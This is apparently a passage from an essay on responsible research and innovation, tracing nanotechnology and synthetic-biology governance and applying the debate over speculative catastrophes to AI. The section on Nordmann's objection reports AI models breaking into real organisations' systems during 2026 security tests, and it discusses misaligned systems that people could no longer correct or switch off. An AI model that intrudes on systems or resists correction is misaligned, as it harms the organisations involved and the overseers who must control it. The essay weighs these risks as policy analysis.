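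The most developed version of this method came from a related project at the same university, STIR (Socio-Technical Integration Research). Erik Fisher, who led it, had first developed the technique over 33 months of working with a laboratory. STIR then ran a shorter version in 30 laboratories in 13 countries, covering nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. A social scientist joined each laboratory, ideally for 12 weeks. When a decision about the research came up, the visitor took the scientists through a fixed series of questions about what they were trying to do, what problem they had run into, what they could do differently and whom the work might affect. The scientists decided for themselves whether to change anything.

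Fisher reported to the National Science Foundation that researchers came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the studies, deliberated more about values in 83 percent, and made practical adjustments to procedures or to the direction of research in 66 percent. The questions seem to have contributed to the adjustments, which were recorded in all 11 studies that used the questions frequently, most of the 11 that used them occasionally, and none of the eight that did not structure the collaboration around them.

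These are striking differences for such a small intervention, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The social scientists chose whether to use the questions, and those who got on well with their hosts may have found it easier both to keep asking and to get results. The people who tried to bring about the changes also recorded them. The adjustments that Fisher describes are also modest. One laboratory found a new approach to an experiment that had failed, and another cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. These improvements may explain why scientists liked having the visitors, but neither shows a laboratory giving up a promising line of work because of what it might do to other people. The visitors had no authority to require that, or even to make the scientists answer their questions.

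In *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*, Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) set out to judge the Arizona centre as a whole by whether its work made scientists more reflexive and responsive, as well as adding to academic knowledge. That is the right test, but the team was not independent, because it included David Guston, who directed the centre; Elizabeth Corley, another of its leaders; and Fisher.

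The centre helped to create an academic field, and *Research Network Emergence*, by Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, studies its part in building a network of researchers on nanotechnology and society. It is less clear that the practice spread. Berube (2018), a communication scholar, complained that large grants sometimes included social scientists as "window dressing", and that a social scientist on a research team probably had no colleague there from the same field. In July 2024, when the national nanotechnology programme was more than twenty years old, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office brought ten social scientists to Washington for a day. One idea from the meeting was that calls for proposals could require or reward the inclusion of social scientists.

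### What members of the public worried about

Neither the code nor the laboratory visits gave ordinary people much of a say. DEEPEN, a three-year project that the Commission funded from 2006, studied their views. *Deepening Debate on Nanotechnology* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) describes discussion groups in Britain and Portugal. Most participants in such studies know almost nothing about nanotechnology, so a questionnaire would have revealed little. Each group met for an evening to talk about technology and see some of the claims made for nanotechnology, then returned for a Saturday workshop. There they imagined a future in which some of those claims had come true, chose the concern that seemed most pressing, and acted it out for another group.

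The same few stories came up in both countries. In one, people get exactly what they wished for and it turns out badly. In another, Pandora's box, something escapes that no one can put back. Davies and colleagues suggest that this story resonates because of real disasters such as Bhopal and Three Mile Island. Others were about the danger of meddling with nature and about new technology making the rich richer. Regulators focused mostly on toxic particles, but these were only a small part of what bothered people.

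The scientists and companies that the project studied, by contrast, described progress as good and probably unstoppable. They tended to think that scientists should do the science and leave its ethical implications to ethicists and society. Davies and colleagues hoped that codes of conduct would disturb this division of labour, because signatories can be held publicly accountable. That hope was reasonable in 2009, but it depended on people signing the codes.

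They also advised organisers of public engagement to stop collecting concerns about speculative futures, concentrate on current and emerging research, and make sure the discussions led to a real decision. They feared that engagement would otherwise become a pleasant conversation that never finished. Following this advice would have made the exercises more useful for deciding what to do about silver particles. But participants had raised escape and irreversible disaster themselves, and a discussion confined to current research would have given them less opportunity to do so.

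### What changed in the rules and the laboratories

EU law on nanomaterials became stricter after 2008. In June of that year, the Commission concluded that existing legislation covered the risks in principle and mostly needed better implementation. The European Parliament disagreed in 2009 and called for a review of the law. Cosmetics rules adopted that year required companies to notify the Commission of products containing certain nanomaterials and to mark those ingredients on the label. Similar labelling rules for food followed. Since January 2020, companies that register chemicals in the EU have had to provide specific information on any nanoscale forms of those chemicals.

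It is hard to credit much of this to the code. The new rules apply to companies and their products, which the code did not cover. They came through ordinary legislation, amid pressure from Parliament and growing evidence from toxicology. The code may have helped keep the subject on the agenda, and its guidelines called for research on toxicity and better methods of measurement, which regulators needed. But governments were already funding such research and would very probably have continued without the code.

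The same problem affects claims about research choices. In the NanoCode survey, 28 percent of those who answered said their organisations explicitly limited certain research practices, and about 40 percent said they took steps to minimise exposure to nanomaterials. Yet 61 percent of respondents to another question said they followed other codes or guidelines, including general standards for laboratory safety and environmental management. Several said their own rules made the EU code unnecessary. STIR has better evidence of influence, because someone in the room recorded what the researchers did before and after a conversation, but the changes were small.

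### From the code to Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe

The code's ideas outlasted it. NanoCode recommended extending the code's principles beyond nanotechnology, and von Schomberg's definition of RRI did something similar at about the same time. Ruggiu treats the code as an early instance of RRI. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's 2024 workshop included a talk on how American nanotechnology policy had inspired the European approach.

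Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, had a budget of nearly €80 billion and was supposed to include RRI throughout. A separate programme, Science with and for Society, received about €460 million, or 0.6 percent of the total, compared with 5 percent in the American genome programme.

In their 2021 retrospective, Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten recount how officials also reduced the content of RRI to a handful of "keys": gender equality, open access, science education, ethics and public engagement. These are worthwhile and fairly easy to count, which a large funder needs. But a project could do well on all of them without anybody asking what the research was for or how badly it might go wrong. The keys largely left out anticipation and the capacity to stop research.

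Novitzky and colleagues found in *Science* in 2020 that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated even the keys, such as ethics, open access and public engagement. Horizon 2020 had the connection to a very large budget that the code had lacked, but this was not enough either. The Commission did not generally make a project's next payment depend on whether the project had done the work these keys called for.

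Horizon Europe, which began in 2021, has no separate programme for science and society, and open science has taken much of RRI's former place. The Horizon Europe regulation still mentions RRI in a passage about involving citizens in setting research agendas, but as of 2026 RRI has no programme or budget line of its own. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor, closely tied to a new European Competitiveness Fund, to start in 2028. Horizon Europe's rules apply until then.

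## Why the tradition set remote catastrophes aside, and whether its reasons hold for AI

The European code of 2008 covered toxic particles but not self-replicating machines, even though those machines had prompted the most alarming headlines about nanotechnology. The people who governed the field had reasons for leaving them out. Scholars of RRI drew a general lesson from the episode, and many of them later applied it to AI.

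### The dispute over self-replicating machines

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined assemblers, devices that would build almost anything by guiding molecules into precise positions. Some would also be able to copy themselves. In the scenario Drexler called "grey goo", these self-copying assemblers escape control and consume all living matter on Earth to make more copies. He also worried about AI, and wrote that replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" both posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

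Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need tiny "fingers" to place atoms one by one. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat for the space available and too sticky to let go of what they picked up.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters the two men exchanged about this. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no fingers and would position whole reactive molecules. He added that the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. An enzyme-like tool that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that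 had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler then described a desktop factory with conveyors and computer-controlled positioning devices, but no enzymes or roaming robots. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Neither persuaded the other, and The New Atlantis, an American magazine, concluded that they seemed to be talking past each other.

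Smalley also objected on political grounds. A widely read essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a thriller by Michael Crichton had spread the idea that nanotechnology was dangerous, and Smalley feared that the public would stop supporting the field. He urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from it. Drexler thought that false reassurance would lead to a worse backlash later, and he called for an independent scientific review. But he also used the danger as an argument for building assemblers, because he believed that failing to develop them would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

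In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop in 2003. Many participants thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), while some experts wanted more work on nanoparticles, which might be hazardous in unpredictable ways. The same year, remarks by the Prince of Wales set off banner headlines about grey goo, as a member of the academies' working group recalled in Physics World. In June 2004 Drexler himself published a paper explaining that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that runaway replicators were still possible in theory. The academies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the following month. Its main concerns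 were the need for urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for regulation to control exposure to them. The report calls nanoparticles "one small area of nanotechnologies", but they became the main subject of the field's governance.

This was a sensible priority, because nanoparticles were already in products and toxicologists could study them. Smalley's chemical objection was a better reason for ignoring assemblers than his worry about public support, because it gave people grounds to think that assemblers would never work. The worry about public support was only a reason to stop talking about assemblers, and it would have applied just as well if they had been feasible.

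### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, made a general argument against such scenarios. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a mistake he thought was common in writing on the ethics of new technology. An author begins with an "if", a technology that might conceivably exist one day, and adds a "then", a moral problem it would create. By the end of the sentence the "if" has dropped out, and the problem seems to need attention now.

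His clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. That makes it a duty to support research that may have almost no chance of success.

Extrapolation can also hide the "if". In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could spell out words on a computer at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they had reached 40. According to the minutes of one workshop, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentrating is a different achievement from transmitting thoughts, so no trend led from one to the other. He also complained that people assume engineers will be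 able to build whatever the laws of nature allow.

Nordmann had three objections to this kind of reasoning. The first is that it presents credulity as foresight. The second is that it uses up ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on "incredible futures" instead of on present developments. For instance, while ethicists debated machines that read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that could change a patient's mood. The third, that we have no standpoint from which to judge radically altered human beings, applies mainly to human enhancement and matters less here.

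AI was among Nordmann's examples. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought this argument moved unfairly from uncertainty to equal probability, and he likened it to creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution absolutely.

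Twenty of those fifty years have passed, and given how capable AI now is, Bostrom's advice looks much better than Nordmann's criticism of it. But Bostrom's style of argument would also have supported preparing for molecular assemblers, which nobody has built, and it is hard to tell the two cases apart in advance.

Nordmann did allow some thinking about the future, and both of his exceptions matter for AI. He approved of how people had dealt with global warming, because they first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. He also thought it legitimate to examine a vision of the future when it "underwrites" currently funded research.

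### Unlikely disasters and the average outcome

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She called speculation a red herring, since what matters is how much value is at stake. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it is severe enough, so a rule that considers only "credible" threats can be less cautious than that analysis.

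An assessment of the typical case can approve a technology that on average does far more harm than good. Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of producing a gain of 1 and a 1 percent chance of producing a loss of 1,000. The median outcome, the middle one when all the possibilities are ranked, is a gain of 1. The mean, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −9.01.

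Scenario workshops can easily make this mistake. If a workshop filled the usual grid of four futures by drawing at random from this example, there would be a 96 percent chance that none contained the loss. Participants instead choose futures that seem plausible to them, which makes the omission even more likely.

By the same arithmetic, preparation that halved the chance of disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, would improve the mean by about 5. It would be worth up to 5 times the likely gain from the technology, although in almost every case it would afterwards look like a waste of money.

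However, the answer depends heavily on the probability.

| Chance of losing 1,000 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +1 | −9.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +1 | −0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +1 | +0.90 |

The technology is worth having if the chance of grey goo is one in 10,000, but nobody in 2008 had data that could distinguish that chance from one in 100, or from zero. Any invented disaster can outweigh every real problem if the imagined loss is large enough. Roache's argument gives a good reason to look at the worst case, but it doesn't supply the probability needed to decide what to do about it.

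In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, answered Roache and others who defended early reflection on advanced nanotechnology. Defenders had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this overlooked what else ethicists could study in the time they spent on mind-reading implants. Their example was remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how people dealt with doctors and hospitals but had received little attention from ethicists. They also noted that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, because such debate made their promises look more credible.

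These are fair points, but how ethicists divide their limited attention is a question of priorities. To show that remote monitoring deserves more attention than some possible catastrophe, one has to compare the stakes and likelihood of each, as Roache was asking. Armin Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, took a middle course. Grunwald accepts that ethics relies on assumptions about the future and wants ethicists to examine how much anyone knows about them. Nordmann and Rip's proposal for regular "reality checks" on technological promises would help with this.

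### What RRI scholars thought of extinction risk in 2014

Miles Brundage knew both sides of this disagreement well. In 2014 he was a doctoral student at Arizona State University under David Guston, who headed its nanotechnology centre. He had also read most of the work on AI by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. Nick Beckstead, a researcher at the institute, asked him how much people working on responsible innovation cared about such threats.

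In *A conversation with Miles Brundage*, Beckstead (2014) reports that people in the field were "not very interested" in extinction risk from AI or in an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement by AI systems. They did sometimes care about the long-term effects of technology on social justice. Social scientists usually found apocalyptic visions implausible and tried to explain them, as one might explain a religious movement, rather than assess them as warnings.

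Brundage gave several reasons why the field set remote catastrophes aside. Technological forecasts had a poor record, and similar fears had recurred throughout history. Many in the field remembered the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a cautionary tale about concentrating on the distant future, and Nordmann's article was one of the texts associated with that view. People in the field preferred to build institutions that could adapt to many possible futures. Brundage also thought that some of them didn't know what the Oxford researchers were claiming. He added that people who study extinction risk look at worst cases, while much technology assessment looks at median cases.

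This is one student's impression of a field, recorded by someone else, and Brundage was openly speculating in places. But it matches what the nanotechnology programmes did, and he was sympathetic to RRI. He called the 2013 framework by Stilgoe and colleagues the gold standard and suggested that such frameworks could help reduce catastrophic risks, though they might be insufficient in the longer term.

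The field's case for building institutions that can adapt is a good response to uncertainty, provided that the institutions survive the first serious mistake. Its appeal to the poor record of forecasting is weaker, because that record is as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as confident alarm. Beckstead's institute often looked twenty or more years ahead, which many in responsible innovation thought was too far to be useful, but capable AI agents were on sale within twelve years.

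Nordmann later extended his criticism to RRI and concluded that it did not need anticipation. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann took anticipation to mean knowledge of what is coming, whereas RRI uses it mainly to question people's assumptions about the future and to show that other futures are possible. Urueña wants a wide range of people to discuss which futures are plausible and which are desirable. This is a good defence against the charge that anticipation claims to predict the future. But a group that sorts futures by plausibility may discard an unlikely disaster at the first step unless it also asks how bad each future would be and whether anyone could recover from it.

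### Doubts about AI catastrophe today

Jack Stilgoe, one of the three people who wrote the RRI framework, remains critical of the way people talk about catastrophic AI. In a conference abstract, *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, he argues that people are imagining risks and responsibilities in ways that "serve the interests of a technoscientific elite" (Stilgoe, 2024). He describes research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) as a problematic form of responsibility because it comes with a fixed idea of where the technology is heading. He also objects to organisations that presume to know what the public is worried about.

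His concern about who defines the risks is serious. A company that presents its product as powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, and if its own engineers decide which dangers matter, they may overlook those that affect other people. But a warning that serves someone's interests can still be true. Drexler's opponents also had an interest, since they wanted funding for nanotechnology to continue.

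Researchers at University College London, where Stilgoe works, asked AI researchers for their own views. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports on a survey of more than 4,000 people in over 90 countries, working in universities, industry and government. One question was open-ended: "What worries you most about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about fifty topics, including these:

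| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

Karanam concludes that AI researchers are mostly concerned with how people use today's systems, and that the results correct the "media hype" about extinction. The share worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry, so the worry was not limited to company staff.

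The survey is good evidence of what comes to mind first, and it shows that extinction is far from the field's dominant worry. It is much weaker evidence that researchers dismiss the risk, because the question asked only for the greatest worry. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance of human extinction but was more worried about jobs might not have mentioned it. Worries about existential risk, control and disempowerment add up to 8.4 percent, which is close to the figure for misinformation and may overstate their share, because one answer could count under several topics. "Malicious use" could mean anything from insulting pictures to biological weapons, so the topics don't separate small harms from very large ones. Karanam also gives no response rate, so it is hard to know whether the people who answered were typical.

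The last row of the table shows that hardly any AI researchers were most worried about the public's lack of say in how AI is governed. This is a central concern of RRI, and few RRI scholars would accept the survey result as a reason to drop it, which makes it awkward to use the survey to decide what deserves attention.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and make a more direct case against the extinction scenarios. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three read each remaining paper for its definition of AI, its claims about timing and probability, and the conditions it assumed.

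Bareis and colleagues criticised many of the papers. Some assumed without argument that machines would become conscious, and many used the term "artificial general intelligence" without defining it clearly. Several gave precise numbers, which Bareis and colleagues think make guesses look like measurements. One put the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5 percent, and another suggested that building AI agents out of language models could cut the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI development depends. They cite Nordmann and conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", or problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

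The criticism of invented probabilities is convincing, and it applies to the calculation above, where the result changed with the number put in. Asking about chips and money is also a good way to test a forecast. But the fact that many papers argue badly for a risk does not show that the risk is small, and the review covers only part of the debate. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that indexed journals leave out some of the research and that much of the discussion takes place in blogs and books. Their search also predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Nor does the risk of losing control depend on machine consciousness, because a system that competently pursues the wrong aim is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

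### How far ahead it is possible to see

In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar proposed a way to separate useful foresight from fantasy. His "technological horizon" covers the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present technology and institutions. Within it, he argues, ethicists should ask which features of a plausible next system would make particular harms more likely, given the companies, laws and habits already in place, rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, if a few large platforms supply everyone's AI agents, those platforms will probably become more powerful, whatever else happens.

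Lazar thinks this kind of work is most valuable when progress is fast, inventions reach users quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence the result. He thinks AI meets all four conditions. He recommends gathering more evidence before trying to decide much about what lies beyond the horizon. But he suspects that even AI capable of transforming society falls within the horizon, because it would probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He also rejects the claim that attention to future risks necessarily takes attention away from present ones. Whether it does is an empirical question, and *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* gives a reason to think speculation can help, because it lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

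Lazar's test treats assemblers and AI differently for a good reason. In 2003 researchers had no working assembler to study, and chemists disagreed about whether one could exist. Researchers today can give a language model a task, watch what it does, change its training and try again.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, questions the division between gradual harm and catastrophe. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the second, AI contributes to many problems, including manipulation, insecure computer networks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. None would destroy a society alone, but together they weaken its institutions until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

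If she is right, RRI's experience with diffuse harm is relevant to catastrophic risk. People who lose jobs or privacy could provide early evidence of a much larger failure. But they might not see how the problems fit together, and a panel that assesses one product at a time might not either. Somebody would have to track the combined effect of many systems that each seem acceptable. The accumulative path also doesn't make the decisive one less likely, and a society that had already lost much of its resilience would respond worse to a sudden emergency.

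### What remains of Nordmann's objection

The warning about misaligned AI rests on three "ifs". Companies would have to build general-purpose systems that act on their own, some of these systems would have to be misaligned, and they would have to become so capable that people could no longer correct them. All of this was speculative when Nordmann was writing. Companies now sell systems that meet the first condition. The second has also been met, for example in 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The third is still a forecast.

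Nordmann's own exceptions now cover much of the subject. Leading AI companies raise money for some of the most expensive research in the world by promising systems that will match or exceed human abilities, so by his standard it is legitimate to ask what would happen if they succeeded. The comparison with global warming is also closer than it was, because people can measure how capable the models are and how often they misbehave. It isn't exact, since climate scientists have a physical model of how emissions warm the planet and nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI system's aims change as it becomes more capable.

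The objection still applies to the third condition. If a model breaks into a company's network during a test, that does not show that it would resist being switched off, let alone that it could defeat everyone who tried to switch it off. To go straight from the break-in to human extinction is to make the move Nordmann described. Each further step needs its own evidence, and a precise probability for the whole sequence deserves the suspicion that Bareis and colleagues recommend.

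His point about scarce attention is much weaker in these cases. A team that investigates a break-in is dealing with a present harm to a real company while learning about a possible future harm. Work on future risks takes more attention away from present problems when it has no present use, as with laws for conscious machines that may never exist.

However, waiting to observe the third condition before preparing for it would be a mistake, because by then people would already have lost the ability to correct the system. Nobody has yet built mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, but biologists have warned against it for a similar reason.

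## Synthetic biology: social scientists in the laboratory and the warning about mirror life

The biologists who warned against mirror life had a well-known precedent in their field. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that a harmless microbe might acquire genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance and escape from an ordinary university laboratory. Most researchers complied, and in February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

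They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its rules for the research it funded on these recommendations.

Asilomar had two features that RRI later recommended. The scientists acted before any accident had happened, and they stopped work while they thought about it. But according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, almost all the participants were life scientists. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Stilgoe (2023) objects that the researchers set the agenda for a meeting about the rules they would have to follow, and notes that some people saw it as an attempt to prevent regulation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained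 at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

The charge about the Asilomar scientists' motives is hard to prove, because they would have asked for credible safety rules whether they wanted to prevent an accident or a law. Luis Campos, a historian of science, says in Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that participants began to set guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. The charge about the agenda is much stronger, because nobody at the meeting represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

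Some of those people soon got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the evening that NIH announced its rules, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and had the scientists explain their plans to non-specialists. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went further than the federal rules by adding a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) report in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* that the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the rules were consistent and enforceable. The two universities must have helped too, but the ordinance clearly didn't drive the industry away.

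### "Human practices" at SynBERC

Synthetic biology, which grew out of recombinant DNA research, tries to design living things the way engineers design machines. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a large centre for it, SynBERC, led from the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* reports that the NSF charged Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist, and Gaymon Bennett with designing a successor to the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project.

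They called their part of the centre "human practices". Rabinow's group complained on its OpenWetWare page, *Rabinow lab*, that the genome programme had placed ethics outside the science and "downstream" of it, where it could only consider the effects on society. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett wanted ethicists, anthropologists and biologists to work on shared problems from the beginning. They said this would require more than giving advice or "submission to oversight".

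The biologists never really accepted these terms. According to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk's *Tücken der interdisziplinären Zusammenarbeit*, a German review, Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book about the experience contains more lows than highs. By Rabinow and Bennett's account, the biologists were mostly indifferent and expected help with regulation and public acceptance rather than questions about their own work. Rabinow also thought that the centre neglected security, while its managers thought he had produced little they could use. By 2011 he had lost the leadership of the programme to Drew Endy, a bioengineer.

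Rabinow and Bennett had asked for much more than the visitors in the STIR project did. They wanted biologists to reconsider what their field was for, and they had no way to make anyone respond. SynBERC had put them in the laboratory from the start, as RRI would recommend, but the biologists still controlled the research and most of the money.

### The UK roadmap of 2012

Claire Marris and Jane Calvert, two British social scientists, had a better chance to influence decisions because they joined a group advising the government on how to develop the whole field. David Willetts, the science minister, had asked for a plan to make Britain a world leader in synthetic biology. *Science and Technology Studies in Policy* (Marris and Calvert, 2020) describes what happened to their contribution.

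The group first met in November 2011, with a chairman from Shell and members from industry, universities and the research councils. It had no members from organisations critical of synthetic biology. Calvert was invited in February 2012, after four meetings, because someone had noticed that nobody in the group covered ethical and social questions. By then the others had largely settled what the roadmap was about. They thought the purpose of innovation was economic growth, and they saw the public as an obstacle to innovation. Their definition of synthetic biology included its potential to deliver applications "resulting in economic growth and job creation". The roadmap three times cited a forecast of a $10.8 billion world market, although the group's members never saw the report containing it, which cost about £3,500.

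Marris and Calvert persuaded the group to rename their draft chapter from "acceptability" to "Responsible Research and Innovation", and wrote about half of it. They wrote that engagement meant "genuinely giving power" to a wide range of people and discussing the purpose of innovation. They also changed the plan's vision from a field that was "widely publicly supported" to one "of clear public benefit", which made the developers responsible for demonstrating the benefit.

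Other members then rushed to finish the report in time for a government spending review. They added the word "continuing" to the chapter's title, in case readers thought earlier research had been irresponsible. They also inserted a prominent subheading, "public acceptability", and two boxes praising what the research councils already did. According to the summary, people could avoid unintended consequences through awareness, training and following existing regulations. In the summary of recommendations, the word "responsible" remained only as an adverb, in advice to "accelerate technology responsibly to market".

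Marris and Calvert don't think anyone did this deliberately. They report that an official on the group said social scientists had made "a real difference" to the group's thinking, and EPSRC acknowledged the roadmap when it published its own RRI framework in 2013. But when Willetts announced £126 million for the field in July 2013, he did not use the word "responsible" in his speech. He had no need to, because the money did not depend on anything in the RRI chapter.

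The episode also shows how RRI can overlook catastrophic risk. Marris and Calvert had hoped that the concept would move discussion away from risks to health and the environment and towards the reasons for doing the research. They had good reason to, because officials were treating risk regulation as a complete answer to public doubts. But this left a group in which some members believed that existing rules covered the risks, others wanted to talk about something else, and nobody had the job of asking what the worst result of synthetic biology might be.

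### Bird flu and the rules on dual-use research

While the roadmap group was meeting, flu researchers were arguing about experiments that could cause a catastrophe. Two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, and NIH had helped fund the work. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

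In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which eventually lasted a year. In March the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in full. The board had little choice, because the viruses already existed, many scientists knew the main results, and it could only advise. Publication was far too late to ask for the first time whether the experiments were a good idea.

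The US government responded on 29 March 2012 with a policy on "dual-use research of concern", which moved the check to an earlier stage. Federal agencies now had to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment that could make these agents more harmful. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to do their own reviews. Both policies applied even when researchers had good intentions. Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that the idea of dual use directs attention to who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they can do anything about it.

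A list is easy to apply, but it contains only dangers someone has already thought of. A laboratory trying to build an organism unlike any known pathogen would not have found that organism on the list.

The rules then changed several times. The government stopped funding certain flu and coronavirus experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017 with extra review. A new policy combining the various rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. The replacement did not appear until July 2026.

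According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research seems to cover all pathogens, with no fixed list. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including experiments that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

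The independent board fixes a weakness in the earlier cases, where the organisation paying for the research usually also decided whether it was safe. But even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said it could be too loose or too strict in practice. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The ban also applies only to federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a law to extend it to privately funded work. Some researchers have since proposed dual-use rules for AI language models, which would face the same difficulty of defining a dangerous capability in advance.

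One of the seven banned categories was mirror life, which US policy had not covered in 2012.

### What the mirror life warning asked for

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some molecules, and several are in clinical trials as medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules and, unlike a medicine, could reproduce.

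In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for nobody to make mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argues that immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and that the viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They judged that drugs and other countermeasures would probably not stop the spread, and that the damage could be irreversible.

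The article's 38 authors included specialists in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology, evolution and biosecurity, and some had hoped for years to create mirror bacteria. Endy, who took over from Rabinow at SynBERC, was one of the 38. The article's description of the group's expertise does not mention ethics or social science.

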